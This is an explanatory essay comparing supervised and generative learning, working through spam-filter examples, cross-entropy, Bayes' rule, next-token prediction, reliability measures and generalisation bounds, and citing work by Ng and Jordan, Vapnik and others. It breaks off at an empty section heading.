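# Objectives and reliability in generative versus supervised learning

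## Predicting a label and modelling a distribution

A supervised model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and then predicts the answer for new cases. Spam filters and many systems that read medical scans are supervised models. A generative model learns which sentences, images or other data are common, which are rare and which almost never occur, and can then produce new ones. Chatbots and image generators are built on generative models.

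A spam filter is trained on emails that each have one correct label, spam or not spam, and in use it assigns the same labels to new emails. A generative model has to respond to any request, and for most requests nobody has written down the correct response in advance. People disagree about whether this leaves generative models without a fixed objective, and about whether it makes them less reliable, more reliable or neither. It is hard to make progress on either question without a few definitions and a little probability.

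### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised classification, an algorithm learns to label new inputs from a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label, drawn from a fixed set of possible labels (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Such a label is a fixed target, meaning an output specified in training as correct for the same task on which people will use and judge the model.

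Their worked example is a short film review. The model turns the review into six numbers, including its count of positive words (three), its count of negative words (two), and whether it contains "no". It multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, of 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts this total to a value between 0 and 1, giving a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers still in wide use.

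To find good weights, the training algorithm needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what occurred. If the review is positive, its loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36, and if it is negative, its loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. The loss is much higher for confident mistakes, reaching 4.6 when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.01. The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss over the training set. Developers then check the model on a test set of labelled examples not used in training, because a model can score well on its training examples just by memorising them.

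### A hundred emails, counted two ways

Four probability distributions come up again and again:

- p(y|x) is the probability of a label given an input. How likely is spam, given these words?
- p(x) is the probability of the input itself, whatever its label.
- p(x|y) is the probability of the input among items with a given label. How common are these words in spam?
- p(x,y) is the joint probability of an input and a label occurring together.

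The joint probability splits in two ways, p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y), and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Take a mailbox of 100 emails and let x be a single fact about each one, whether it contains the word "free".

| | Contains "free" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not spam | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

A discriminative model represents only p(y|x). For this mailbox it consists of two numbers, both found by counting. The probability of spam is 30/36 = 0.83 for an email with "free" and 10/64 = 0.16 for an email without it.

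A generative model describes the distribution of the data, whether p(x), p(x|y) or p(x,y). Here it needs three numbers. The share of spam is 0.4, the share of spam that contains "free" is 30/40 = 0.75, and the share of legitimate mail that contains it is 6/60 = 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives

p(spam|free) = (0.75 × 0.4) / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83

which is the same answer, as it has to be when both models use the same counts exactly. To choose a label one can even skip the division, because p(x) is the same for every label. A generative classifier picks the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y), here 0.30 for spam against 0.06, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) applies this rule to modern image and text models.

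The generative model also gives the share of spam that contains "free", which cannot be calculated from 0.83 and 0.16 alone. Another mailbox might have 72 emails that contain the word, 60 of them spam, and 64 that do not, 10 of them spam. Its discriminative model would be identical, but 60 of its 70 spam emails would contain "free", a share of 0.86 compared with 0.75 in the original mailbox.

The generative model can also produce new examples by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to stated probabilities. A program picks "spam" with probability 0.4, then includes "free" with probability 0.75 if it picked spam and 0.1 if it did not. A thousand draws would contain about 300 spam emails with "free" and 60 legitimate emails with it. This toy model represents an email only by the presence or absence of one word, so the draws would not be readable text.

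### Supervised and generative are not opposites

A method can be both supervised and generative, although people often treat the two as alternatives. "Supervised" means that the training data has labels, while "generative" and "discriminative" describe what the method models. Naive Bayes is the standard example of a method that is both supervised and generative.

Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* defines a generative classifier as one that learns p(x,y) and then computes p(y|x) with Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes does this by counting words in a labelled training set, much as above, but adds a small constant (typically 1) to the counts, so the estimate for "free" in spam becomes (30 + 1)/(40 + 2) = 0.74 instead of 0.75. The constant matters for rare words, because without it one word that never appeared in the training spam would reduce the probability of the whole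 email under "spam" to zero. The method is supervised because the counts need labels, and generative because it models the inputs.

Nearly every real email is unique, so nobody can count how often a whole email occurs in spam. Naive Bayes instead multiplies the probabilities of the separate words, under the "naive" assumption that words are independent of each other within each class. If "free" and "offer" always appear together, the second word adds no information, and the probability of spam is still 0.83. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, getting 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.225 for spam against 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006, which gives a probability of 0.97. It still picks the right label, but the probability is far too high. As *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) explains, logistic regression avoids this assumption. It does assume a fixed formula for the log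 of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities.

The line between generative and discriminative models is less firm than the names suggest. Ng and Jordan take a single family of models and fit it in two ways. With yes-or-no features, fitting inputs and labels jointly gives naive Bayes, and fitting only the labels given the inputs gives logistic regression. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) shows that naive Bayes can also be used discriminatively, and concludes that the usual definitions do not produce two separate families. It seems safest to read the two terms as descriptions of which distribution someone fitted and how they use it.

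The difference can still matter a good deal in practice. Wellesley College's *Classifying with Regression*, a set of course slides, illustrates it with pictures of cats and dogs. A generative classifier builds one model of cat pictures, including details such as whiskers, ears and eyes, and another of dog pictures, then checks which fits a new picture better. A discriminative classifier only has to tell the two apart. If the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and the cats do not, it can rely on collars and ignore everything else. The collar is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Such a classifier does well on pictures that follow the same pattern, but it mislabels a cat wearing a collar as a dog.

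### Texts and images cannot be listed

A classifier takes an input x and predicts a label y. Generation usually keeps this notation but goes from y to x, so y is the request and x is the result. In *Black box behavioural modelling*, Shone and Hillel (2025) want to generate realistic daily schedules for people with given attributes, such as age or access to a car. A discriminative model could predict from a schedule whether the person has access to a car. Shone and Hillel instead need p(x|y), the distribution of schedules among people who have access to one.

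Besides their direction, the two tasks differ in that all the possible labels are known beforehand, while the possible schedules are not. Shone and Hillel give a deliberately simplified example, a day of 24 one-hour slots with only two activities to choose from. This allows 2^24 schedules, over 16 million, while real datasets typically hold tens of thousands. Nearly every possible schedule is therefore missing from the data, and to generate unseen ones, a model has to learn how probability is distributed over all of them. Text has far more possibilities, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of just twenty words.

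A language model copes by breaking the text into small steps. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × p(x₃|x₁,x₂) × …

This equation is exact for any distribution over sequences, but a neural network has to estimate the factors, and those estimates are approximate. Each individual factor does have a list of possible answers, the vocabulary, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the next word is itself a kind of classification, with one class per word. A language model therefore runs a classifier repeatedly, and multiplying the probabilities it outputs gives a model of whole texts.

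In the current draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show the steps on the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program draws "all", it adds the word to the text and computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Models that generate from left to right, using their own earlier output at each step, are called autoregressive.

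A prompt fixes the first tokens of a text, and the model gives a distribution over what follows, so prompting is conditional generation. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be probable, and "Darwin" even more probable after "Charles", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. No step in the calculation looks up the author. The model produces the right name because it is a probable continuation, and it favours true answers only insofar as they are also probable continuations. Prompting can also turn a language model into a classifier. For example, the prompt can contain a review and ask for its sentiment, and the label is chosen by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

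Generating text also requires a rule for choosing tokens from the distribution. Always taking the most probable token gives identical text on every run, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities lets in odd ones that spoil the sentence, because improbable tokens are so numerous that one is chosen fairly often. A common compromise is to divide the network's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

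Training on plain text needs no labels from people because the text itself contains the next token. This is called self-supervised learning, since the model learns to predict part of the data. The loss is again cross-entropy, which is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 if the next token in the text was "all" and −ln 0.08 = 2.53 if it was "that". During training the model always continues from the real text, even after a bad guess, whereas in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

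A base model is a generative model that has been pretrained on a large body of data but not trained further. Post-training is further training of a base model on demonstrations, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks with checkable results. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that gradually turns training images into noise, so they can start from pure noise and produce a new image.

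Wrong labels affected models of p(y|x) and p(x|y) very differently in one experiment. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained classifiers and diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In the harshest condition, half of the training labels were randomly wrong. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4%. The share of the diffusion model's images that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6%, while a standard measure of image quality stayed fairly stable. That stability fits their remark elsewhere in the paper that a mislabelled image still gives a model information about p(x).

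Much of the diffusion model's decline, which Peng and Jin call catastrophic, would occur even with a perfect fit to the training data. If half of the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, an exact model of p(x|cat) will generate something else half the time. The classifier's task is easier because it only has to predict the most common label, and "cat" is still by far the most common label on pictures of cats.

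### What reliability consists of

"Reliable" covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. The most obvious is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. A filter that flags every email containing "free" classifies 30 spam emails and 54 legitimate ones correctly in the mailbox above, so its accuracy is 84%. With free-form text, someone must first decide what counts as an error. A hallucination, a plausible but false output that the model did not copy from its data or prompt, is a fairly clear case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, whose apparent AI errors included references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court.

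Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a filter gives each email in a group a 0.83 probability of being spam, about 83% of them should turn out to be spam. A filter can be well calibrated without being useful. If 40% of the emails in a mailbox are spam, a filter that gives every email a 0.4 probability is perfectly calibrated on that mailbox but does not help separate spam from legitimate email. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore also measure whether a system's confidence is higher on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

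A model is robust to distribution shift if it still performs well when the data it is used on differ from its training data. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, write P for the distribution behind the historical data and Q for the distribution in which a decision will be applied. Q may differ from P because the system moves to a new region or season, or because the people involved react to one another. For example, spam senders might learn to avoid the word "free", so that only 4 of 40 spam emails contain it, while 6 of 60 legitimate ones still do. The correct probability of spam is then 0.4 with or without the word. A filter based on the old counts still outputs 0.83 and 0.16, and its accuracy drops from 84% to 58%. The generative version fails just as badly, but it is easier to repair here because only one of its three numbers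 has changed (from 0.75 to 0.1), whereas both of the discriminative version's numbers have.

Consistency means getting the same result when the same task runs again. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the success rate p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². A system that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0. A system that fails every time scores the maximum of 1, because they want to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their other dimensions of reliability are robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, meaning a bound on how much harm a failure does. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In everyday use, "reliability" surely includes accuracy too, since people would not call a filter reliable if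 it mislabelled the same emails every day.

Another measure is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and stops, or passes the case to a person, instead of inventing a conclusion. They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. Abstention needs to be considered alongside the other measures, because a system that abstains on everything makes no errors.

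The last property is an error rate that people can know before they rely on the system. Engineers in other fields expect this. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, and the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. Changing the model, prompt or tool can invalidate it. They also complain that reports of AI failures rarely record how much a system was used, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the number of incidents.

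A spam filter's accuracy is fairly easy to estimate. If the filter labels 84 of 100 randomly chosen test emails correctly, its true accuracy is probably within about 7 percentage points of 84%, as long as future mail resembles the test mail. To estimate the accuracy of a chatbot that takes any request, someone would first have to decide which requests belong in the test set and what counts as a correct response to each.

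## Whether generative models lack a fixed training objective

The claim that a generative model has no fixed objective can mean at least three things: that no definite formula scores the model during training, that the formula does not specify what the model is for or which outputs are right, or that developers later replace the formula with others. The first is false, at least for pretraining. The other two are largely true, and the dispute about reliability is mostly about the second.

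### Pretraining has a definite loss

Developers pretrain a language model with cross-entropy, the same loss they use for a spam filter. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, derive it from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's distribution q is from the distribution p that the training text comes from:

KL(p‖q) = average of ln p(x) − average of ln q(x), over texts x drawn from p

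The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. It equals the average log-probability that the text's distribution assigns to the text, minus the average log-probability that the model assigns to it. Training cannot change the first average, which depends only on the text. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount.

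Suppose that "a cup of" continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61. The average loss rises to 0.76 for a probability of 0.9 and to 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. No prediction gives a lower average loss than 0.61, so the true distribution minimises the loss, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it. A spam filter's loss works the same way, so the best output for an email containing "free" in the earlier mailbox is 0.83, not 1.

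The distribution p is harder to specify than the loss. Baptista and colleagues define it in principle by all the text on Earth, but developers train on a filtered sample and often retrain with different proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose to improve scores on particular benchmarks. The choice of data therefore reflects some of the developers' views about what the model is for, even though the formula for the loss stays the same.

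Other generative models use other losses. For a diffusion model, developers add noise to a training image and score the network on how closely it estimates that noise. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first scores well when the second misclassifies its images. This is probably the closest any common method comes to a changing loss, because the second network keeps changing, but the formula that links the two networks stays the same throughout training.

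### Is the next token a label?

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that supervised learning is the central paradigm of modern AI, including generative models. On this view, a label shows how good the current guess is and which way to correct it, whether or not a person wrote the label. Methods differ mainly in how much work it takes to obtain the labels. People have to label pictures of cats by hand, but not the next tokens in a text or the noise added to an image. Chess is harder because the only raw signal is a win or a loss at the end of a long game. Developers therefore train a network to predict how promising each position is, using the final result or the network's own later estimates as labels.

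One objection is that almost any kind of learning counts as supervised by this standard. Rothschild accepts that the relabelling is trivial by itself, but bases the argument on networks being able to solve the relabelled problems, which they cannot always do. For example, general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them unless someone builds in special help.

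McAllester (2017) had already called the next word a label in the course slides *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*. The slides still reserved the word "unsupervised" for learning from data available in massive amounts, which McAllester admitted was not a mathematical definition.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining as density estimation, a classic unsupervised learning problem in which "density" means a probability distribution over data. They treat the word-by-word procedure as incidental, comparing it to the way people speak one word at a time. Usage is not settled. Baptista and colleagues mention "supervised pretraining" as a name for the same procedure, while *PretrainRL* (2026) uses both "self-supervised" and "density estimation" for it within a few lines.

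There is no mathematical disagreement here, since the KL divergence for whole texts is exactly the sum of the average divergences at each token. The word "label" can still mislead. If a web page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then "Sydney" is the label at that point in the text, and the loss falls as the model gives it more probability. The label is correct for predicting the page, even though it is the wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has raised the general worry that people optimise one objective here while wanting another. A spam label, by contrast, is a fixed target. Rothschild seems right about how the learning works, but that does not mean a language model has learned from correct answers to the questions people will ask it.

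### The loss does not specify a task

OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-2, released in 2019, without a specific task in mind. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reason that a system for one task must model p(output|input), while a general system must model p(output|input, task), and that ordinary language can express the task as part of the text. They trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. They wanted to avoid assuming in advance what the tasks would be, so they did not choose pages to resemble a particular benchmark, though that would have improved performance on it. On a reading comprehension test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

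Radford and colleagues start their explanation with text that happens to contain demonstrations of a task, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. The supervised loss for translation is the language-modelling loss counted only on the French words, so a model that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the French words as well as possible. The model's translations are only as good as the demonstrations, and the researchers found that learning in a simplified version of this setting was much slower than with explicit supervision.

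LAMBADA, another of their tests, shows the effect of leaving part of the task unstated. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, and GPT-2 was right 52.66% of the time. Most of its wrong answers were reasonable continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence had to end there. Filtering out very common words, which seldom end a sentence, raised accuracy to 63.24%.

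A clear task may still have many right outputs. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies problems where any one correct answer will do. A maths question can have millions of valid written solutions, and a model succeeds if it produces any of them, even one that people rarely write. Matching the distribution of human answers is a much more demanding goal. Suppose each question has three correct answers, and a demonstrator might use any one, any two or all three in equal proportions. The demonstrator then has seven possible ways to distribute their answers to each question, and about 282 million combinations over ten questions, all consistent with the same rule for what is correct. Joshi and colleagues prove that minimising cross-entropy can fail to learn in such a setting, even when another method succeeds with a number of examples that grows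 only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

A demonstration shows that one answer is correct, but not whether any others are. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. In the first case, A is acceptable for every question, along with either B or C depending on the question. In the second, B and C are acceptable for every question and A never is. Someone who sees the full set of acceptable answers to a single question knows which case holds, and can avoid errors by always answering A in the first case or B in the second. But if the demonstrator never uses A, no number of demonstrations will show which case holds. Even where demonstrations do suffice, when questions have up to three correct answers, halving the error rate can take roughly eight times as many demonstrations in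 the worst case, compared with about twice as many full sets. Web text is weaker evidence than a demonstration because nobody has certified that the answer it contains is correct.

These are worst cases, and in practice the pretraining loss is a good guide to performance on many tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, with several strategies for expanding the training data. All of them fall on one curve relating loss on held-out text to benchmark results. This is slightly less impressive because the result on the harder benchmarks was the probability the model gave to the reference answer, which is itself a form of cross-entropy. There are also exceptions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies a penalty on large weights in a one-billion-parameter model. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, did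 noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

### Prompts that the training text would not contain

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next token, but that objective can be described in several ways. It could be to predict the next token of any text, of typical internet text from around 2019, or of text drawn from the actual training set in the proportions OpenAI used. The last description is the most faithful to what happened, but it leaves no fact about how well GPT-3 meets its objective on a prompt from outside that set. This seems acceptable in a description of training, because training gave no signal on such prompts and one can only ask what signal it would have given. But users mostly type such prompts, so for their purposes it is more useful to ask what sort of model the developers wanted and why this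 training should have produced it.

An idealised distribution over texts covers more openings than a finite training set, but still not all of them. As Kalai and colleagues note, it implies a distribution over continuations only for openings with a nonzero probability. For any other opening, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested what a model does in that situation. They trained a small transformer, the usual type of network for language models, on strings like "aabb", which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model openings like "abaa", which break the order rule and so never occur in training. The model still made the counts match 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. They also trained two more models with an extra loss term, one with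 helpful data and the other with misleading data. These reached the same minimal test loss but matched the counts at very different rates, so cross-entropy cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others.

Strange prompts have tiny but nonzero probabilities in real text, so how the model continues them barely affects its average loss. If a prompt accounts for one case in a billion, and the model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.001 instead of 1, the average loss rises by about seven billionths.

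Pretraining is better described as lacking a fixed target than a fixed objective. Neither a language model's pretraining loss nor a spam filter's loss constrains what the model does with unfamiliar inputs. A person can still judge whether a new kind of email is spam, because the task extends beyond the training data, but there is no correct continuation of "abaa". Someone who asks a chatbot an odd question wants a true or helpful answer, but that standard comes from the user and was never applied in pretraining.

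### Later stages use other losses

Most people never use a base model directly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents the training stages of one open model. Its developers built the base model by pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, continuing with about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science, mathematics and reasoning, and then extending it to longer texts. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

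Supervised fine-tuning often keeps the cross-entropy formula and changes only the data, as Baptista and colleagues explain. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the formula with

loss = −(average reward) + β × KL(model‖reference model)

The reward typically comes from another network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reference model is a copy from before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Both terms are averages over the model's own outputs, whereas pretraining averages over human text. The distribution of human text no longer minimises the loss. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The loss is lowest when the model gives the rewarded answer 88% of the time with β = 0.5, or more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

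Developers may also revise this loss many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes feedback training in production as a process in which developers keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. Each version has a definite loss, but no single loss accounts for the finished chatbot. Some later stages of training supply fixed targets, such as the known answer to a maths problem, so an argument about base models may not hold for the systems people use.

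## The case that a fixed target makes learning reliable

The developers of a spam filter want correct labels, and training scores the filter against correct labels. On one view, this match matters most for reliability. Because an error means the same thing in training and in use, mathematics can link the error rate in training to the one users will experience. Nothing similar links a language model's pretraining loss to the truth or usefulness of its answers.

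### A guarantee for supervised learning

The simplest version of the link concerns a finite set H of models that the training algorithm might end up with. A model's training error is the share of the n training examples that it labels wrongly. Its test error here means the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

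test error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where |H| is the number of models in H, and δ is a small chance of failure that someone picks in advance.

The usual proof, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes, starts with one model, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its training error is an average over a random sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, shows that with n examples, the chance that the training error is more than ε below the model's true error is at most e^(−2nε²). With a million examples, there is at most about a 1% chance that the training error is too low by more than 0.15 percentage points.

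A training algorithm, however, chooses its model by how well it does on the training examples, so it tends to find models that do better on those examples than on new ones. Suppose a thousand filters label emails by tossing a coin. Each filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labeling ten emails correctly, so there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That filter will still do no better than chance on the eleventh email.

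The proof deals with this by adding up the chances, a step called the union bound. If each model has at most an e^(−2nε²) chance of looking too good by more than ε, the chance that at least one of them does is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. The result covers every model in H at once, so it holds however the algorithm chose among them, even if it minimised cross-entropy rather than the number of errors.

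There are 2^8000 possible models with 1,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) stored in 8 bits each, so ln|H| is about 5,545. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6 and the margin is √(5,550/2,000,000) = 0.053, or about 5.3 percentage points. If the training error is 2%, the test error is at most 7.3%, with 99% confidence. The margin is small for so many possible models because their number enters only through its logarithm. The number of examples matters much more, and with 10,000 the margin would be 53 points.

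The guarantee requires no knowledge of the data's distribution, but the training examples must be independent draws from it, and future cases must come from it too. A thousand copies of one email do not count as a thousand independent examples, and once spam senders learn to avoid the word "free", the guarantee for the old filter no longer applies. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a philosophical survey by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, adds that the probability 1 − δ describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. A particular sample may be unrepresentative, and then the training error can be badly misleading.

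### Optimising one objective and wanting another

In *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015) contrasted supervised learning with learning from unlabelled data. They called supervised learning "robust, reliable, and highly successful in practical applications" because it amounts to minimising the training error, and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, is very good at that. An unsupervised loss contains no information about which of many possible tasks the user has in mind, so the model that minimises it may be no use for that task. For example, a model of email text could lower its loss a great deal by learning how people write greetings and signatures, but this would do little to help separate spam from legitimate mail.

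The researchers proposed an unsupervised loss with a closer connection to the task. It rewards a classifier if its outputs, taken together, have the same distribution as real labels. A perfect classifier gets a perfect score on this loss, but a bad one may too. If half the emails in a mailbox are spam, a filter that gets every label wrong still produces the right proportions. The researchers therefore looked for tasks with long sequences of labels, where far fewer wrong answers fit the overall pattern.

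One experiment used the text of *The Origin of Species*, with each letter replaced by a digit according to a fixed rule, and each digit then replaced by a random handwritten picture of it. A network had to learn to read the pictures by making runs of 20 predictions look like runs of 20 digits from the converted text. This alone did not produce an accurate classifier. With four labelled pictures added, the test error was 4.7%, while with only two it was 72%. The network evidently learned mostly from the unsupervised loss, but it needed a few fixed targets to become usable.

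In 2015, Sutskever and colleagues could also point to the disappointing record of unsupervised learning. By 2023 language models had changed that, and Sutskever's talk *An Observation on Generalization*, given at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, made a narrower claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, the talk presented supervised learning as mathematically well understood, because a low training error and a suitable model size guarantee the result. Unsupervised learning works in practice, but it optimises one objective while the user cares about another, and no matching theorem explains why this should help. (The talk went on to suggest an explanation based on compression.)

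### The cost of solving a more general problem

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, had a related reason to prefer direct methods. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) advises anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Someone who knows the full distribution of the data can answer any question about it, including which label is most likely. But estimating a distribution is in general an ill-posed problem, so small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimate. Estimating the distribution may therefore take far more data than predicting the label directly.

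Vapnik gives the example of separating two groups, each of which follows a bell-shaped distribution over many measurements. Deriving the rule from the distributions requires estimating how every pair of measurements varies together within each group. For n measurements, that rule has n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, or 5,150 if n is 100. A linear rule, which gives each measurement one weight, needs only about 100. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended the linear rule even when the longer rule is correct in theory, and Vapnik reports that the longer rule seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements.

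People still use this advice. King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply it to detecting unusual activity, such as a security breach, in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*. A sudden large data transfer may be normal for a user who runs backups and suspicious for a database administrator. They therefore model behaviour given the user instead of modelling the two jointly, and the conditional model did better across eight benchmark datasets. Their training data had no labelled anomalies, so a narrower problem can help even without a fixed target. The advice is less useful to the developers of a chatbot, who don't know which problems people will bring to it.

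Ng and Jordan tested the preference for direct methods on naive Bayes and logistic regression, the generative and discriminative versions of one family of models. With unlimited data, logistic regression fitted to minimise errors does at least as well as naive Bayes. Both methods produce linear rules, but logistic regression fitted this way converges to the best one, while naive Bayes converges to the one its independence assumption implies, which is usually worse.

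Naive Bayes may reach its limit with far fewer examples, though. The number of examples logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number naive Bayes needs can grow with only the logarithm. Going from a thousand features to a million would multiply the first number by a thousand and the second by two. This again follows from a union bound, because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately by counting, and the number of examples needed to get them all about right at once grows only logarithmically with how many there are. For the error rate to settle equally fast, most features must also carry some information about the label, and few cases can lie close to the boundary between labels.

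Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes and logistic regression on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The results mostly followed the theory: naive Bayes did better at first, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets that were probably too small. Ng and Jordan presented these results as a correction to the belief that discriminative classifiers are almost always better, so their paper supports the case for such classifiers only where labelled examples are plentiful.

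Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, analyzed how generative models perform when their assumptions about the data are wrong. They divide a model's avoidable error into approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data, and estimation error, which comes from having too little. The generative fit has the smaller estimation error if the assumptions are right, by a quarter in one small example, but both of its errors end up larger if they are wrong. Its estimation error then generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, while the discriminative fit's shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a hundred times as many examples, the generative fit's estimation error would fall to a tenth of its previous size and the discriminative fit's to a hundredth.

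The discriminative fit keeps the faster rate because it is trained on the same loss used to test it, the log loss on the labels. This is probably the most direct mathematical support for the view that using the same loss for training and testing makes learning reliable.

Liang and Jordan also had both kinds of model label the words in *Wall Street Journal* articles as nouns, verbs and so on, using 45 labels. The generative model assumes, roughly, that each label depends only on the one before it and each word only on its own label, which is not true of English. After training on 38,000 sentences, the generative model labelled 93.5% of the test words correctly, and the discriminative model 95.6%. The researchers then used the fitted generative model to produce artificial sentences, for which its assumptions were true by construction. When both kinds of model were trained on 1,000 of these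 sentences, the generative model was more accurate, with 89.8% correct against 87.9%.

Liang and Jordan point out that generative models could still do better than discriminative ones with moderate amounts of data, even though real data never fit a model's assumptions exactly. Theory about ever larger samples, they note, exaggerates the harm from slightly wrong assumptions. Xue and Titterington (2008) warn against extending conclusions about naive Bayes and logistic regression to all generative and discriminative classifiers. Every classifier in these two comparisons learned from labels, so the results favour modelling the label directly but do not measure what a model loses by having no fixed target at all.

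### Networks too large for the formula

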